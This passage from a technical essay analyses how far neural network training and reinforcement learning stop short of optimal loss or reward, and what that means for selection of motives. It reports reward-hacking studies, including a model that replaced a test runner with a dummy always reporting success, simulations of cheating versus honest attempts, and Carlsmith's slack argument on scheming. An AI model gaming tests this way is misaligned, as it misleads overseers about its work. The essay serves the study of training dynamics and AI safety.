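It is less clear whether the student had stopped at a local minimum. A two-dimensional slice through the loss surface showed the student and the teacher in separate low regions, but the full surface has many more directions, and the loss could still have been falling along some of them. The student's agreement with the teacher was also still rising slowly after thousands of epochs.

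Students sometimes do match their teachers closely. A small digit classifier taught by a network with the same architecture agreed with it on more than 99% of test images when it had enough training examples. A ResNet-56 student matched its teacher almost perfectly on CIFAR-100 training images when training used only light random cropping and flipping. Heavier changes to the images reduced agreement to about 60%, and adding 50,000 artificial images reduced it to 95%.

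Copying one network may also be harder than learning the original task. Many functions classify the training images correctly, but a perfect copy must reproduce all the teacher's probabilities, including the odd ones. So the test shows that training can miss a global minimum by a wide margin, but it doesn't measure how much loss typically remains when a network is trained on ordinary labels.

In *The energy landscape of a simple neural network*, Gamst and Walker (2017) built an extreme case by choosing the 136 weights of a tiny network by hand so that its output was a smooth curve with a rapid zigzag on top. They then trained networks with the same architecture on points from that output. None of the 320,000 training runs found a perfect fit, and most learned the smooth curve but missed the zigzag. The fitted networks' Hessian eigenvalues were all positive, though most were close to zero,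 so these networks were probably at or very near local minima that were far from global ones.

They expected trained teachers to be much easier to copy than hand-built ones, because training tends to produce smooth functions. The ResNet-20 experiment shows that even a trained teacher can be hard to copy.

### Starting small networks from large ones

Pruning offers another possible test. A developer removes the least useful weights or neurons from a trained network and usually trains the smaller network further. If the pruned network then has a lower training loss than a network with the same architecture trained from random weights, the random start led training to miss better weights. The pruned network has a similar advantage to the ResNet-20 students that started close to their teacher.

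Nvidia's small Minitron language models did better than small models pretrained in the ordinary way. However, their developers combined pruning with distillation, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of starting from pruned weights. A pruned model also benefits from the data and computation used to train the large one. Unless a small network trained from scratch gets comparable data and computation, it might do worse simply because it trained for less time.

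### Why ordinary training catches up in language models

Kim and colleagues note that developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small language models. The largest controlled comparison does not support the conclusion this trend might suggest, that ordinary pretraining regularly misses much better weights, but it does support a more modest one.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from their teachers' probabilities, at a temperature of 1. To compare them with ordinary models, Busbridge and colleagues measured how well they predicted the actual next token in held-out text. They found that:

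- With a modest number of training tokens, a student with a good teacher had a lower loss than an ordinary model of the same size.
- With enough tokens or computation, ordinary training caught up. The point at which it did so came later for larger students.
- The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. Improving the teacher helped at first, but a teacher that was too good for its student eventually made the student worse.
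- Counting the computation spent on training the teacher, distilling one student never beat spending the whole budget on ordinary training.

The "yes" example shows why ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough data. A student that copies the teacher's probability of 0.88 also copies its error, so its population loss stays about 0.002 nats above the irreducible loss, however many examples it sees. An ordinary model's error shrinks with more examples because the noise in the labels averages out. With 100 appearances of the context, its estimate is typically off by about 0.03, which adds 0.005 nats, so the student has the lower loss. With 1,000 appearances, the typical error is about 0.01, which adds only 0.0005 nats.

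The teachers also trained on different text from the students, so a student benefited indirectly from text that an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens never saw. This advantage is closer to having more data than to having a better optimiser.

The experiments show that a language model trained on limited text does not reach the lowest population loss its architecture allows, since a student of the same size can do better. The scaling-law floor implies the same thing. But Busbridge and colleagues also found that, with unlimited data and a fixed model size, even the best teacher would not take the student below the loss that ordinary training approaches. They measured only held-out loss, so a separate region of much better weights, like the one the ResNet-20 students missed, could still exist without either method finding it.

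## How far reinforcement learning stops from the highest reward

Most arguments about the motives of AI systems concern reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Three things can keep a model trained this way from earning the highest possible reward:

- Developers may add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- The model may never try the behaviour that would earn the most, and training can directly reinforce only what the model tries.
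- Training ends after a finite number of updates, often while the reward is still rising.

### The best policy under a penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. If the scoring is partly random, r(y) is the average reward for that response. Training with a penalty aims to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

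The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting one, and β sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

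r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Therefore

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Physicists and control theorists used this exponential form long before language models existed. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

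If one response earns δ more than another, the best policy multiplies the starting odds between them by exp(δ/β). The size of this factor depends heavily on β:

| Difference in reward | Factor with β = 0.05 | Factor with β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 22,000 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁴³⁴ |

For example, suppose a starting model solves a task honestly 90% of the time and exploits a flaw in the test the other 10%. Honest solutions earn an average reward of 0.99, and the exploit earns 1. With β = 0.05, the best policy uses the exploit about 12% of the time, so even a perfect optimiser would hardly change the model's behaviour. This leaves a lot of what Joe Carlsmith calls slack. With β = 0.001, the best policy uses the exploit 99.96% of the time. A perfect optimiser would therefore largely preserve behaviour that earns slightly less reward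 only if the shortfall is small compared with β.

The penalty alone can't explain large shortfalls in reward, such as when trained models still fail many of the problems they practise on. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the penalty is β = 0.05, the best policy's odds of passing are about 5 × 10⁸ times the starting model's. If the starting model passes 1% of the time, the best policy fails only about once in 5 million attempts. The penalty would matter for extremely rare behaviour. If only one type of response passes, and the starting model produces it once in a billion attempts, the best policy would produce it only 33% of the time.

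Without a penalty, pass/fail rewards don't single out one best policy, because a model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much reward as one that varies its correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that a very small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the starting model with its failures removed. In a toy example with five responses, the starting model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and each of the two wrong ones 0.25. As the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero, the best policy's probabilities for the correct responses approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which keeps their original proportions. A real network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and Dymetman argues that lowering β then tends to concentrate the model on a few correct answers.

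In practice, training may not move the model towards the optimum in the formula. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, point out that the usual way of adding the penalty to GRPO gives biased gradients, so training does not optimise the stated objective. With another common estimator, placed directly in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages out to zero, so on average it doesn't constrain the model. We therefore can't infer the penalty's actual strength from the published value of β.

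### Why more reward can be worse

Developers originally had a good reason to stop short of the highest reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so the response with the highest score may not be the one people like best.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this problem using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and then optimised a language model against each proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

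They measured distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted two formulas to the gain in gold score:

- For reinforcement learning, the gain was d(a − b log d).
- For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, it was d(a − bd).

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. If the proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. The gold score eventually fell, so the errors did more harm than such noise would.

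In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It made training settle closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance from that model was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports overoptimisation in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fits those results too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. They found that the gain grows roughly as

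√min(K, log M),

where K is the allowed KL divergence and M is the number of human comparisons. Moving further helps only until K reaches about log M. Doubling the data raises that limit by just 0.7 nats, and doubling the limit takes the square of the original number of comparisons. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

"Highest reward" is ambiguous when the reward comes from a learned proxy, because a model can be well below the highest proxy score and still close to the best result by the standard developers care about. The proxy score is the one that matters for arguments about what training selects, because it determines the updates.

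### How many developers still use the penalty

Developers train many newer reasoning models on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer. This avoids the risk of overoptimising a reward model, although the trained model may still learn to exploit flaws in the checker. Developers now often make the penalty very weak or drop it.

Several recent training recipes use a weak penalty or none, although Shah and colleagues still called it ubiquitous in December 2025. In October 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues) left it out of its starting recipe, "in line with large-scale training reports". *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varied the penalty's strength by subject and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. Among smaller models from 2026, *Euston* (2026) used β = 0.001, and *Aryabhata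 2* (2026) had no penalty because the starting model would not fit in memory alongside the one being trained. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two more large-scale efforts that trained successfully without it.

Shah and colleagues found that the penalty can still stabilise training when the responses come from an outdated copy of the model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in small experiments starting from random weights, GRPO collapsed without a penalty of 0.04 when reward came only at the end of a task. However, that penalty was for moving away from a recent copy of the model, so it limited how fast the model changed but not how far it could move in total.

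These recipes may not be representative, but they make it risky to assume that a penalty of around 0.05 preserves slightly suboptimal behaviour in current reasoning models. With β = 0.001 or no penalty, if behaviour that earns 0.01 less reward survives, it has to be mostly because training didn't reach its optimum.

### Plateaus below the maximum

Khatri and colleagues studied how reward grows with computation in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They trained models to solve mathematics problems and measured the pass rate on 1,000 similar problems held out of training. After the earliest part of training, the pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve,

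R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For the best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a run achieves 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid, and 99% at ten times. Near the ceiling, halving the remaining gap takes about 1.4 times as much computation, compared with 6.7 times as many tokens to halve the data term in pretraining. In the longest run, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

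The fitted ceiling for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.61, with an error margin of about 0.02. So even unlimited training with this recipe would leave the model failing about 39% of its attempts. Some of those problems may be beyond any model of that size that has to answer within the length limit, but the ceiling also depended on details of the recipe:

- The software that generates responses and the software that updates the weights compute slightly different probabilities. Using higher precision in the final layer to reduce this mismatch raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.
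- Larger batches and longer responses raised it too, although both slowed the early part of training.
- A much larger model had a higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the computation.

Raising the precision did not change the architecture, so the architecture could reach a higher reward than the first ceiling of 0.52. A flat reward curve, like a flat loss curve, shows only that the model has stopped improving under a particular training recipe. The precision change mattered much less for the 8-billion-parameter model after Khatri and colleagues had made their other improvements, which suggests that different changes can remove the same obstacle.

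In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that reward usually plateaus far beyond the computation available for most reinforcement learning. The S-shaped curve fitted the first 200 steps of two runs very well, but so did a formula without a ceiling, in which reward rises steadily with the logarithm of computation. When they continued the runs to step 350, the one on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the one on mathematics and programming began to level off. A fitted ceiling is therefore weak evidence of a real plateau unless the run has continued long enough for the curve to bend.

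### How little each update can teach

A pass/fail score also provides little information for training. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a long reasoning attempt may produce more than 10,000 tokens and end in one score, which contains at most 1 bit. Late in pretraining, each token provides around 3 bits.

Cheng and colleagues used 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, so their first 200 steps produced about 1.6 million scores. Those scores contain at most 200 kilobytes of information, and the model has 14 billion parameters. The amount of information limits what the model can learn from the scores. It doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour changes, because a single bit can matter a lot if it shifts the model towards one general strategy instead of another.

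In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed the weights 10 to 100 times less than distillation or fine-tuning on worked examples. The main component of the change also grew almost linearly during training. Weights normally slow down as they settle at an optimum, so this steady movement is some evidence that the runs ended before reaching one. The small size of the change is weaker evidence, because a short move in the right direction can raise the reward a lot.

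### Behaviour that training never samples

More updates don't necessarily help if the model never tries the best behaviour. In GRPO, each response's advantage is its reward minus the average for its group. If one of four responses passes, its advantage is 0.75 and the others get −0.25, so the successful response becomes more likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that correct responses outside the sample get no direct positive reinforcement, even when the algorithm's penalty is included.

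Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested how rare a behaviour can be before reinforcement learning fails to reinforce it. They pretrained small language models on puzzle games. In one example, a key opens a chest on 80% of tries, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the lock has changed 5% of the time, the best policy is to switch to the hammer after the key fails twice. They controlled how often the pretraining games showed that switch, then applied GRPO without a penalty.

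The switch was learned in 21 of 30 runs when the games showed it in 1 of 23 decisions, but in none of 90 runs when they showed it in at most 1 of 232. In those 90 runs, training reduced the switch's small starting probability by between a quarter and a half, because the key still earned plenty of reward.

The chance that a run learned the switch rose with the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. One run in ten learned it with about 10 such groups, half with 35, and nine in ten with 80. Longer training produces more of these groups, so it could teach a behaviour that had seemed out of reach. With four to eight times the original training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

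We can apply the same count to a language model, although the threshold of 35 comes from models with at most 85 million parameters and changes with the training settings. Suppose a behaviour appears and succeeds in 1 of 10,000 attempts. About 0.16% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, so it would take about 22,000 groups to get 35 successful ones. The first 200 steps of Cheng and colleagues' runs had 102,400 groups, which would be more than enough. At one success in a million attempts, we would expect fewer than two of those groups to contain a success, and training would probably miss the behaviour.

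However, a model can learn to take an action in a situation where it never tried that action. In successful puzzle runs, the model almost always learned to switch to the alternative tool on all nine rules tested. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned the general skill from the other rules. Similarly, a model that learned to exploit one kind of test could then exploit another kind it had never exploited in training.

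Larger models also mostly build on what they can already do. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's solutions to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model never used it. On BoxNet, a planning task where the starting model rarely succeeded, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On most tasks, particularly in mathematics, that share fell even as single attempts succeeded more often, because training had made some rare but useful strategies rarer.

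### Exploits that went unused

An exploit that fools the test may earn the highest reward available, but the model has to find it first. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied what happens after a model learns to cheat, by training models in programming environments from Anthropic's real training. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the Anthropic researchers reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to discover exploits unaided. They therefore told the model about the exploits, either in synthetic training documents or in the prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute also used synthetic documents in a 2026 reproduction with open models.

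Yudelson and Ivanov then tried reinforcement learning alone. They trained two open models, GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of programming tasks with exploitable tests. They didn't tell the models about the exploits or use a KL penalty, but they arranged the tasks to encourage exploration. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. GPT-OSS even learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

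The models did not make full use of other exploits. On one set of software-repair tasks, GPT-OSS learned to skip the tests, but Kimi never found an exploit. In another environment, both models found an exploit that worked on every problem, but it had not become their main method when training ended. Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with a longer run.

The trained models also missed exploits in new test environments. In a maze task, they could have looked through the files, found the program that calculated the reward and exploited it. They usually tried their first idea and stopped, though the few times a model did look, it succeeded. The weights did not change during these tests, so the results aren't direct evidence about what training can find, but they do show that training on many exploits had not produced a model that searched reliably for the highest reward. The researchers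 caution that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and that a small penalty for long responses may have discouraged searching.

Anthropic's experience differed from this one, so unused exploits are a poor basis for a general safety claim. The environments were different, and so was how readily the models tried exploits at the start. A model that never samples an exploit can come to sample it often enough to learn it if the prompt contains a hint, the training text describes the exploit, or the training budget is larger.

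## How training chooses between behaviours of nearly equal loss

Very small differences in loss or reward can shape a model even if it finishes training far from the optimum. Its distance from the optimum depends on everything it has not yet learned, but many arguments about motives depend on selection strength, which is how fast training shifts a model towards one behaviour over another for a given difference in loss or reward.

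In the two-weight bowl, L = ½(100x² + 0.01y²), gradient descent can eliminate a small contribution to the loss while leaving one a hundred times larger mostly in place. Starting from (0.01, 10) with a learning rate of 0.01, it removes the error in x in one step, which lowers the loss by 0.005. The error in y adds 0.5 to the loss, and most of that remains after a thousand steps.

### Slack

Carlsmith (2023), in *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)*, uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the highest reward. Carlsmith compares low-slack training to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high-slack training to a firm where employees can drink martinis at lunch and only need to make some profit sometimes. If a kind of model would earn less reward than it could, that is a strong reason to doubt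 that training would produce it when there is little slack, but a weak reason when there is a lot.

Carlsmith guesses that pretraining has less slack than reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce slack by training longer and on more data. The guess about pretraining is plausible, because pretraining provides a signal on every token, while a long attempt in reinforcement learning may receive only a single score. But Carlsmith admits to having no good way to make the notion of slack precise, and says it may turn out to be misleading.

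The term "slack" is imprecise partly because it covers both distance from the optimum and selection strength. A firm can be far below its maximum possible profit and still fire anyone who earns it slightly less than a colleague does. Low profits alone therefore don't show that its employees are free to goof off.

Slack also doesn't affect which behaviour training produces when two behaviours earn exactly the same reward. In Carlsmith's example, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold objects in training. A model with the goal of getting anything gold earns as much as one with the goal of getting gold coins, so training could produce either, however strong the pressure for reward. More pressure would only rule out models that collect fewer coins. To tell them apart, developers would have to add situations where the two goals lead to different rewards,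 such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin.

### Small differences in pretraining

Suppose a fact matters on one token in a million, and knowing it lowers the loss on that token by 2 nats. Learning the fact then lowers the average loss by only 0.000002 nats. The Chinchilla formula, with its original coefficients, puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.16 nats above the floor for its size, which is 80,000 times as much. If a gap of 0.16 nats meant that training was insensitive to all smaller differences, Chinchilla could not have learned the fact.

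But the fact would come up about 1.4 million times in Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens. Each time the model gives the right token a low probability, that token contributes a large gradient in roughly the same direction. The 0.16 nats come from other things the model has not learned, and they don't prevent it from learning this fact.

The puzzle models of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues allow a more precise check, because the researchers wrote all the pretraining text themselves. They trained models with 10.7 million parameters on one pass through 9 million games and varied how many games contained each rule. Even when a rule appeared in only 900 games (1 in 10,000), the models learned to switch tools more often after more failures, though they responded less to each failure than they did for common rules.

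For the common rules, the models' probabilities were within two percentage points of the correct ones on average. For example, when a lock changes 5% of the time, the correct probability of switching after two failures is 57%, and the models gave 56%. An error of two points there would raise the loss on that decision by only about 0.0008 nats, and the decision comes up in a small share of games. Pretraining had removed errors larger than this.

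Other large differences in loss persist for a long time. In Sahasrabudhe's experiment, the model went thousands of steps without using the two-character selector, although using it would have lowered the loss by about 3 nats. Gradient descent follows the slope at the current weights, so how low the loss is at other weights doesn't determine how soon training reaches them.

### What an ideal Bayesian learner would do

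Some arguments treat training as if it weighed every possible network by how well it fits the data and how simple it is. Bayesian inference does this exactly. It multiplies each predictor's starting probability, called the prior, by the probability that the predictor assigned to the data. If two predictors' losses differ by an average of Δ nats per token, then n tokens of data multiply the odds in favour of the one with lower loss by exp(nΔ).

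A common way to favour simplicity is to halve a predictor's prior probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Over 1.4 trillion tokens, a difference of only 10⁻⁹ nats per token multiplies the odds in favour of the better predictor by e¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 2²⁰²⁰. That predictor would still be favoured even if it took about 2,000 more bits to describe. For a learner with this prior, almost any consistent difference in loss would be decisive.

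Neural networks complicate this because many settings of the weights can produce the same predictor. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, accounts for this by measuring how much of the weight space around each low point has nearly the same loss. If the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest in a region shrinks as ε^λ when ε gets smaller, then λ is the region's learning coefficient. In the bowl with two weights, the area shrinks in proportion to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss did not depend on y, only the width along x would shrink, as √ε, and λ would be ½. A lower λ means more of the nearby settings work almost equally well.

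For large n, a Bayesian learner prefers the region with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. A region with lower loss but a higher learning coefficient therefore loses at first and wins once there is enough data. With 1.4 trillion tokens, log n is about 28, so an advantage of 10⁻⁹ nats per token, worth 1,400 nats in total, cancels a difference of 50 in the learning coefficient. That is very little for a network with billions of weights. So even an ideal Bayesian learner might choose the higher loss if the better solution had to set a few hundred more weights precisely.

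### Why gradient descent can behave differently

Gradient descent follows one path through the weights and never compares all the possible networks, but it can still resemble Bayesian inference. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained small classifiers many times from different random weights until each fitted all the training examples, then counted how often each pattern of answers on test examples appeared. The frequencies were close to an estimate of the Bayesian probabilities. This supports the idea that training has a Bayesian-like inductive bias among equally good fits. Because every network fitted the training data perfectly, the experiment doesn't test how sensitive training is to small differences in loss.

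A simple calculation shows how far training can diverge from Bayesian learning. Suppose a network predicts in one of two ways and uses the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training adjusts. If the better way lowers the loss by Δ, the loss falls at a rate of Δp(1 − p) as z rises, so a difference a thousand times smaller takes a thousand times as long to have the same effect. A run just long enough to raise p from 50% to 99.5% when Δ is 0.000002 nats, as for the rare fact, would raise it only to 50.7% if Δ were 10⁻⁹ nats. A Bayesian learner with Chinchilla's data would put almost all its probability on the better way in both cases.

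AdamW might move faster than this, because its rescaling enlarges the updates to a weight whose gradient is small but consistent. The advantage is smaller if noise from other tokens makes up most of the gradient, because AdamW then divides by the size of the noise.

Gradient descent can also miss a much better solution. The ResNet-20 students reached their teacher's weights only when they started nearby, although a Bayesian learner would have strongly favoured a perfect match given enough data. So training can select strongly between behaviours it can easily move between while hardly selecting at all between distant regions of the weights.

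### Two behaviours in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, how strongly training favours one behaviour over another also depends heavily on how often the model tries each. Suppose a model uses behaviour A with probability p and behaviour B otherwise, and A earns δ more reward on average. Two standard models describe how training then changes p.

The first, replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary biology. Each type in a population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. With learning rate η, each training step raises p by about ηδp(1 − p), so the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), rise by about ηδ per step, however rare A is. If p starts at 1 in 10,000, the log-odds start at −9.2, and the model reaches even odds after about 9/(ηδ) steps.

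The second model is plain policy gradient on a single logit z, again with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The expected reward rises with z at a rate of δp(1 − p), so each step adds ηδp(1 − p) to z. While A is rare, this is only about ηδp, because the model rarely produces A and so training rarely reinforces it. Reaching even odds therefore takes about 10,000/(ηδ) steps.

| Starting probability of A | Replicator dynamics | Plain policy gradient |
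|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 108 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 10,017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 1,000,027 |

(The figures are the steps to even odds, in units of 1/(ηδ).)

With ηδ = 0.001, a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 would take about 9,200 steps under one model and 10 million under the other. Both models end at the same optimum, so we can't predict from the optimum which behaviour a run of ordinary length would produce. A KL penalty with weight β would stop the behaviour from becoming more likely once its log-odds had risen by δ/β, but many current training recipes barely use one.

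Real language models match neither rule exactly, because one set of weights affects behaviour on many prompts and optimisers rescale the steps. Sampling matters too, since both formulas describe averages and a real run may never sample a rare behaviour. In the experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues where switching tools was rare, 138 of 210 runs learned to switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. Group size also changed the odds. With 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch in groups of 4 but only 1 of 10 did in groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little to what the model learns from the first.

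Their other runs, where switching was common from the start, give a rough idea of selection strength. If the lock changes 5% of the time and the model has only one more try, switching after two failures wins about 57% of the time, against 34% for trying the same key again. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the models' average probability of switching after two failures rose from 56% to 77%. After one failure, where switching wins only 21% of the time and the same key wins 63%, it fell from 22% to 10%. Both changes are about 1 in log-odds. If selection were proportional to the difference in reward, a difference of 0.01 would have changed the log-odds by less than 0.05 in the same run. Selection on small reward differences was therefore weak in these runs, partly because the decision after two failures arises in only about 9% of games.

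Larger runs can select for much rarer behaviours and smaller differences. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks. A behaviour that appears in one attempt in a million would come up about 100 times in such a run, even if training never made it more likely.

### How dividing by the spread magnifies small differences

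The standard version of GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a group of eight responses contains four with a reward of 1 and four with a reward of 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. If the rewards are 1 and 0.99, the advantages before division are only +0.005 and −0.005. But the standard deviation is also 0.005, so after division they are again +1 and −1. The algorithm pushes just as hard for a difference of 0.01 as for a difference of 1. (A small constant in the denominator weakens this only for differences that are very small indeed.)

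This happens only when nothing else makes the rewards differ. If other differences between the responses give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.5, an advantage of 0.01 becomes 0.02.

Pass/fail tests fall in between. In the earlier example, honest solutions pass 99% of the time and an exploit always passes. In a group of 16, usually every response passes and the model learns nothing from that group. When one honest solution fails, its advantage is −0.94, or −3.9 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Averaged over all groups, this division makes selection for the exploit about four times as strong.

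The magnification grows as a model gets better, because rewards vary less once most attempts succeed. Training can therefore become more sensitive to small differences near the top of the reward scale, even when the reward curve might make it look as if little more is happening. This effect depends on the algorithm. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, for instance, used a version of GRPO without the division.

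### When the starting model decides

The research group Geodesic simulated a model that could fail a task, attempt it honestly or cheat. They assumed that the model could solve 80% of the tasks honestly and that cheating always worked, so the average rewards were 0, 0.8 and 1. They used plain policy gradient, in which each option's logit changes in proportion to its probability multiplied by its advantage.

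Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of an honest attempt, a 1% chance of cheating and a 49% chance of failing. The average reward is then 0.41.

| Option | Probability | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.195 |
| Cheating | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.006 |

Cheating has the larger advantage, but the logit for honest attempts rises about 33 times as fast, so the model first learns to do the tasks honestly. Once almost all attempts are honest, the average reward is close to 0.8, so honest attempts have almost no advantage left and cheating slowly takes over. In this setup, training with exact gradients always reaches the highest reward eventually, but a run of ordinary length may stop long before that. Under replicator dynamics, cheating would instead gain on honesty from the first step.

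Training on randomly sampled attempts makes the outcome less certain. In Geodesic's simulations, some starting points led to honest behaviour with exact gradients but to cheating when the model happened to sample cheating early. Smaller batches and higher learning rates increased this variation.

If two options earn exactly the same reward, replicator dynamics keep the ratio between them unchanged, but plain policy gradient increases the share of whichever starts out more common, because the model samples and reinforces it more often. Geodesic applied this to motives by simulating an aligned and a misaligned way of thinking that led to equal performance on the training tasks but different behaviour elsewhere. Whichever was more common at the start came to dominate, and the reward curves looked the same in either case. These are simulations with a handful of numbers, as the researchers stress,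 and language models may not behave this way.

### Traits that the reward ignores

A trait can spread without affecting the reward if it tends to appear in responses that get higher reward for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes between generations.

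Let s be a score for how much of the trait a response shows, and let ω be the probability of the response after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait after the update is the average of ωs over the old responses. Since ω itself averages 1, the change in the trait is

ΔT = average of ωs − average of s = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between how much training promotes a response and how much of the trait it shows. The full equation has a second term for cases where the score of the same response changes between updates. This can happen if the trait is a pattern inside the network, but not if it depends only on the text.

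For example, suppose half of a model's responses are correct, and a confident tone appears in 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. If an update raises the share of correct responses from 50% to 51% and treats all correct responses alike, ω is 1.02 for correct responses and 0.98 for wrong ones. The share of responses with a confident tone then rises from 50% to 50.2%, although nobody rewarded the tone itself.

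Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then used 512 other questions to measure how often changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions hardly affected models whose training suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or models that had trained without suggestions.

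A model that always follows suggestions that are right half the time gets only half the answers right. So training had strongly selected a behaviour that was far below the highest possible reward, though the model may have been too weak to do better, since it had to answer with a single letter and no working.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that appeared more in correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that appeared more in wrong answers became weaker. Most of the change happened in the first three to five updates, while the model kept improving at the task.

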